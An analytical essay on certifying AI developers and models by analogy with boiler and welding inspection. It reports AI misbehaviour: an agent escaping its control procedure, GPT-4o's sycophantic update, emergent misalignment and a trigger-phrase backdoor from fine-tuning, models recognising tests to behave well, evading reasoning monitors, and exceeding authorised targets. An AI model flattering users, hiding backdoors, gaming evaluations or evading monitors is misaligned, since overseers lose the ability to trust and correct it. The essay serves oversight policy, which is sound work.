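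A developer could test supervisors by giving them records of an agent's work with a few violations hidden among thousands of harmless actions, then measuring how many they caught and how long they took to stop the job. The test would also show how many agents one person can supervise. OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, and no supervisor could read everything a group that size did.

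ASME requires welding operators to pass another test before they work without automatic joint tracking, and a similar rule would be useful for engineers at AI developers. OpenAI generally requires staff who use Codex to turn on Auto-Review, which checks actions that look risky and sends them back to the user. An engineer who has only worked with Auto-Review may have learned to rely on it, and should have to show that they can spot a dangerous action unaided before supervising an agent without it.

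The procedure deserves the most attention because it limits the harm from both a bad agent and an inattentive supervisor. It would cover what the agent can reach, which actions need approval, and who can stop it. The Coast Guard accepts this reasoning for fully automatic welding, where it tests the procedure and exempts the operator from testing. That exemption would go too far for AI agents, because in September a fault in the procedure let the agent out, and OpenAI needed both monitoring software and people to deal with it.

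Developers also use AI to check safety work. In Anthropic's August risk report, Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment risk in Claude models. The review may catch errors that tired people miss. But a person should still have to sign the assessment, because Claude has no professional commission to lose and could miss a problem if it shares a blind spot with the models under review.

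### Blame and the right to refuse

Personal marks could easily make junior staff take the blame for decisions they didn't make. Suppose a manager gives a new evaluator one afternoon for a test that normally takes a week. The evaluator finds nothing and signs the result, and somebody later uses the model to attack a hospital's computers. The record has the evaluator's name on it but may not include the deadline the manager set.

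Boiler repair partly avoids this problem because the welder only marks the weld, and other people sign the repair report. An AI developer could do the same by keeping evaluators' names in internal records and making a senior person sign the decision to release. The records should also show how much time, computing power and access the evaluator had, so that an investigator could tell whether a poor test was due to carelessness or a lack of resources.

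The benefit of a signature depends on whether the signer can withhold it. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the officer could say so if he found a capability report unconvincing, before the company relied on it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has less power, because the company's leaders can reject its recommendations. The board committee above it can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 Update* (2026).

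Those two requests are better evidence that a check works than any list of responsible officers. A committee is also harder to punish than one employee, whose salary and career depend on the company. But each committee member can assume that someone else has read the test results, which is less likely when one person has to sign.

The two arrangements can work together. A named evaluator could have the right to refuse to sign, and a refusal would go to the board committee, which could overrule it only in writing. OpenAI already lets any employee nominate a safety incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. Outside evaluators could also have the right to report that somebody had refused to sign, much as Apollo may report that OpenAI has declined to attest to a finding. A manager who wanted to replace a reluctant evaluator with a more agreeable one would then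 have to expect questions.

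## AI systems that change after certification

An evaluator who signs off a model has tested one version of it, with particular tools and settings. The developer may replace that version within weeks, and a customer may connect new tools the same day.

A general objection to certifying AI is that a certificate could become false without anyone knowing. A certificate records what an examiner found on a certain date. People can rely on it later only if the certified thing has stayed the same in the ways that matter, or if somebody notices each important change and checks again. AI systems change often, the people who change them don't always tell anyone, and a small change can have large effects.

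Boilers change too, but corrosion often follows a pattern that an engineer can measure. The new plate at Loy-Lange lost roughly 0.008 inch a year, so an inspector who measured it after two years could have predicted that it would be too thin after about four. Boiler rules rely on this predictability when they set inspection dates, and they require separate checks when a boiler is altered. Even slow and familiar changes can kill people if nobody inspects for them, as happened at Loy-Lange.

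An AI model's weights do not deteriorate over time as a boiler does. But people keep changing the model or what surrounds it at unpredictable intervals, so an inspector would not know when to return.

### What changes, and who can see it

| What changes | Who changes it | Whether the developer can see the change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer | Yes |
| System prompt | The developer, or a business building on the model | Yes, if the text passes through its service |
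| Tools, such as web search or email | The developer, the business or the user | It sees the model's requests, but not always what the tool does with them |
| Surrounding software | The developer or the business | Only its own software |
| Computing effort per answer | The business or user, within the developer's limits | Yes |
| Fine-tuning for a particular use | Customers | Yes on its own service, no on downloaded copies |

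The developer can see most of these changes when customers use its own service, though with millions of customers it can't examine many of the changes closely. Once somebody downloads a model's weights and runs them elsewhere, the developer sees none of the changes. Customers know their own prompts and tools, but may not know that the developer has changed the weights.

The table omits changes to safeguards, such as the filters on a model's answers, and changes in who oversees the system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, covers both.

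### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI changed the weights of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had combined several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One of them rewarded answers users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

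Before the release, OpenAI tested the model's abilities, behaviour and safety, and tried it on a small number of users. The results were generally good and the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for this kind of flattery, known in the field as sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' doubts.

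OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update went against OpenAI's published Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so the company didn't announce it in advance. If a regulator had asked OpenAI to report only major changes, the company might well have left this one out.

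### Fine-tuning that spreads

Fine-tuning can have effects that are hard to predict from the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice. On eight selected questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

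A comparison experiment used the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a computer security class. The model trained on these conversations did not show the broad misbehaviour. A developer that screened customers' training data by looking only at the model's half of each conversation therefore could not have distinguished the harmful set from the harmless one.

In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The model gave misaligned answers to the open questions about 50% of the time when the phrase was present and less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent. An evaluator who didn't know the phrase would probably have passed the model.

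The effect varies between models, and GPT-4o mini hardly showed it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid it by varying the learning schedule for one narrow task, but no run that learned the task equally well stayed better aligned. They had more success predicting it from activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads a question. With activations from before the fine-tuning, they could predict how well aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards. An inspector might one day use this to choose what to ask after a change, but it would not show in advance whether a customer's data will cause the problem.

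The damage seems easy to repair once somebody finds it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI restored a model's good behaviour by training it on a few hundred harmless examples.

Betley and colleagues showed that changing one narrow skill can alter seemingly unrelated behaviour. They chose bad data on purpose, so their rates don't show how often ordinary fine-tuning goes wrong. Still, while a boiler inspector can usually concentrate on the new weld and the steel around it, an AI inspector can't assume that a change affects only the skill the developer meant to change.

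### The same weights in different software

A model's results can also change a great deal when its weights don't. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar computer games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%.

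The difference was the harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines as the software around a model that controls its tools and what information it retains between requests. In the standard harness, the model retains only the notes it selects. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

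For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much computing the model does before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
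| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort made a large difference in the standard harness and almost none in the adapted one. In the standard harness, the model did better with no reasoning than with a little, so more effort didn't always help. A welder who passes the test on thick steel is also allowed to weld thinner steel, but an evaluator who tests a model at one setting can't safely infer how it will do at the next.

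Testing every combination would be expensive. The 12 runs in the table cost about $359,000 for one model on one benchmark. Repeating them with every combination of four system prompts and three sets of tools would take 144 runs and cost more than $4 million, if the cost per run stayed about the same.

A model can even change the system around it by writing its own tools. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code, the model wrote a new set of tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that modelled guards' patrols. An inspector who had approved a list of tools beforehand would not have seen these.

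ARC-AGI-3 measures puzzle-solving, not danger, and it may depend more than most tests on what a model remembers between moves. But tests of hacking skill also take many steps, so a model could look harmless when tested in a poor harness and become dangerous when a customer puts it in a better one.

### How many models one certificate would cover

At Anthropic's recent pace, a three-year certificate like the one for boiler repairers would have to cover about 43 new models. ARC Prize's results page lists Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, followed by Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and, on 9 November, Fable 5.2. That is six new models in the 153 days after Fable 5, or one every 25 or 26 days.

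This estimate is rough because the dates are those of the tests, not the releases, the list leaves out Mythos 5, and five busy months may not be representative of three years. ARC Prize had tested an earlier model, Opus 4.7, by 1 May, so Anthropic produced at least eight models in the past year. At eight a year, the three-year certificate would cover 24 models.

Even 43 models would be few enough to inspect. A busy boiler contractor may do more repairs than that in three years, and an inspector has to accept most of them one by one. If an outside team needed six weeks for each model, two teams could inspect all 43 in 129 weeks, within the certificate's three-year life.

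Changes between named models are harder to deal with. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year without giving it a new name. Changes to prompts, tools, harnesses and customers' fine-tuning would add far more. No inspector could look at them all, so somebody has to decide which ones need a new inspection.

### What the EU counts as a substantial modification

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". CERRE explains that this is a change that wasn't foreseen or planned for in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk rules or modifies its intended purpose. Anyone who makes such a change, including a customer, takes on the provider's legal duties. The boiler code's distinction between repairs and alterations has a similar purpose.

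One of CERRE's examples is a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. It later uses the software to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds in their attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos from candidates. This is probably a substantial modification. Several smaller changes are harder to classify:

- The retailer lowers the score that an applicant needs to reach the shortlist, using a control that the seller provided.
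- It retrains the software on the past year's applications, which may slightly shift how well it works for different groups.
- The seller replaces the general-purpose model inside the software with a newer one, and the accuracy changes significantly.

A change doesn't require a new assessment if the provider planned and documented it at the original one. The FDA's change-control plans work on the same principle. A provider can therefore avoid later assessments by describing a wide range of future changes at the start. This is reasonable if the provider has evidence that the system stays safe across the whole range, but an assessor who accepts a long list of changes without that evidence is approving systems that nobody has examined.

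The definition also works poorly when several systems depend on each other. CERRE imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another company's system uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first system retrains it on more patients, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But the scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may work less well, even though nobody has changed it and neither system on its own has had a substantial modification.

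A general-purpose assistant is harder still, because it has no original assessment of an intended purpose to compare changes with. A company that builds a recruiting tool on one becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it leaves the model unchanged. It is less clear what happens when a company buys the assistant for all its staff and some of the personnel department use it to compare job candidates. An assistant that can plan and use tools might also start doing high-risk work that nobody assigned it.

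CERRE wants the EU to publish lists of changes that do and don't count, as it has for medical software. These would help the retailer with its shortlist, but would help less with surprises like the GPT-4o update, because whoever wrote the lists would have to know beforehand which changes were dangerous. As of June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the subject.

### A third of the original compute

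The EU treats changes to general-purpose models differently. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models, according to Freshfields. Even above the threshold, the company's duties cover only the modification.

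Suppose a model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A customer then fine-tunes it on 6,000 examples, the number Betley and colleagues used, with 500 tokens in each, for a total of 3 million tokens. Compute rises roughly in line with the number of tokens, so the fine-tuning takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. The customer could repeat it more than a million times without reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

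A new system prompt, tool, harness or effort setting uses no training compute, so it can't reach the threshold either. The original developer's own changes don't count, because the Commission treats any further training by that developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, "never a new model" (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). The GPT-4o update would therefore not have created a new model, however much compute it took.

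The Commission set the threshold high to spare businesses that make minor adaptations, and the original developer keeps its own duties throughout the model's life. The threshold is a sensible way to decide who has to do the paperwork, but it would be a bad way to decide when to inspect a model again, because the amount of compute is a poor guide to how much the behaviour has changed. The Act's test of purpose partly helps, since it applies to a company that turns an assistant into a recruiting tool, but it would not apply to a customer whose fine-tuned assistant has become malicious while its purpose stayed the same.

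### Certifying the process instead

If nobody can say reliably which changes matter, it may be better to certify the organisation. Anthropic might release 43 models in three years, but it will probably use the same committees, records and release rules for many of them. An inspector who understood those processes would know something about each of those models, including any built after the visit.

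The GPT-4o case gives this argument some support. Without seeing the update, a reviewer could have compared the Model Spec with OpenAI's list of release tests and noticed that the company discouraged sycophancy but didn't test for it. The reviewer could also have asked what happened when expert testers disagreed with the user figures, and how quickly the company could restore an older model. OpenAI's ability to do that quickly limited the harm to a few days.

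But OpenAI already had a release process in April 2025, and the bad update went through it. A reviewer who only checked that staff had run the required tests would have found no problem. A gap in a shared process can also affect every model that goes through it, so a reviewer's mistake about the process could matter more than a mistake about a single model.

Certifying the developer also does little about changes that other people make. It could cover how the developer screens fine-tuning on its own service, but not what happens to downloaded weights or inside a customer's harness. A boiler company's certificate doesn't cover what the hospital does with the boiler afterwards either, but somebody else inspects that boiler later.

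### When the tests stop working

An AI developer's process for testing and releasing models can change almost as quickly as the models. After the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, to test for sycophancy and sometimes to let volunteers try a model first. These were improvements, but a certificate issued in March 2025 would soon have described an outdated process. A boiler contractor needs its inspector's acceptance before it changes its manual. The same rule could be harmful at an AI developer if it delayed a test that the developer needed to add the day after discovering a new danger.

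A test can also lose its value even if its written procedure stays the same. In July 2026 ARC Prize recorded a score of 7.78% for GPT-5.6 on ARC-AGI-3, and in early September it recorded 99.95% for GPT-6 with an adapted harness. The harness explains part of the jump, but GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% even in the standard one. Once several models score close to 100%, the test can no longer be used to measure how much more capable the next one is.

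When models can recognise tests, their results can improve as the tests become less informative. Imagine a model that misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, evaluators will see it misbehave 0.2% of the time. If its successor misbehaves just as often in real tasks but recognises 99% of tests, the observed rate will fall to 0.02%. The developer could report a tenfold improvement although users were no safer.

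OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that OpenAI built after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test measured whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards on its released version, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The scores don't show whether GPT-6 Astra behaves better or recognised the test more often.

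GPT-6.2 Astra then showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both findings come from OpenAI's safety report. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from them that, unless OpenAI changes course, people should assume later Astra models will always know when someone is testing them. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, but a reviewer can't assume a test that worked on GPT-5.6 still works on GPT-6.2.

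Certifying models instead of developers would not solve this problem, because an inspector who examined every model would use the same tests and get the same misleading results. Instead, certificates should last longer for some parts of a developer's process than for others. The rules on who can stop a release, how staff record incidents and how the company restores an older model could stay useful through several generations of models, but the company's tests may need checking again with each generation.

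A reviewer could ask the developer to show that its tests still work by hiding a trigger phrase, like the one Betley and colleagues used, in a copy of the newest model. If evaluators can't find the fault, the clean results for the released model should count for much less. Finding it would be less conclusive, because accidental faults may be harder to find than planted ones.
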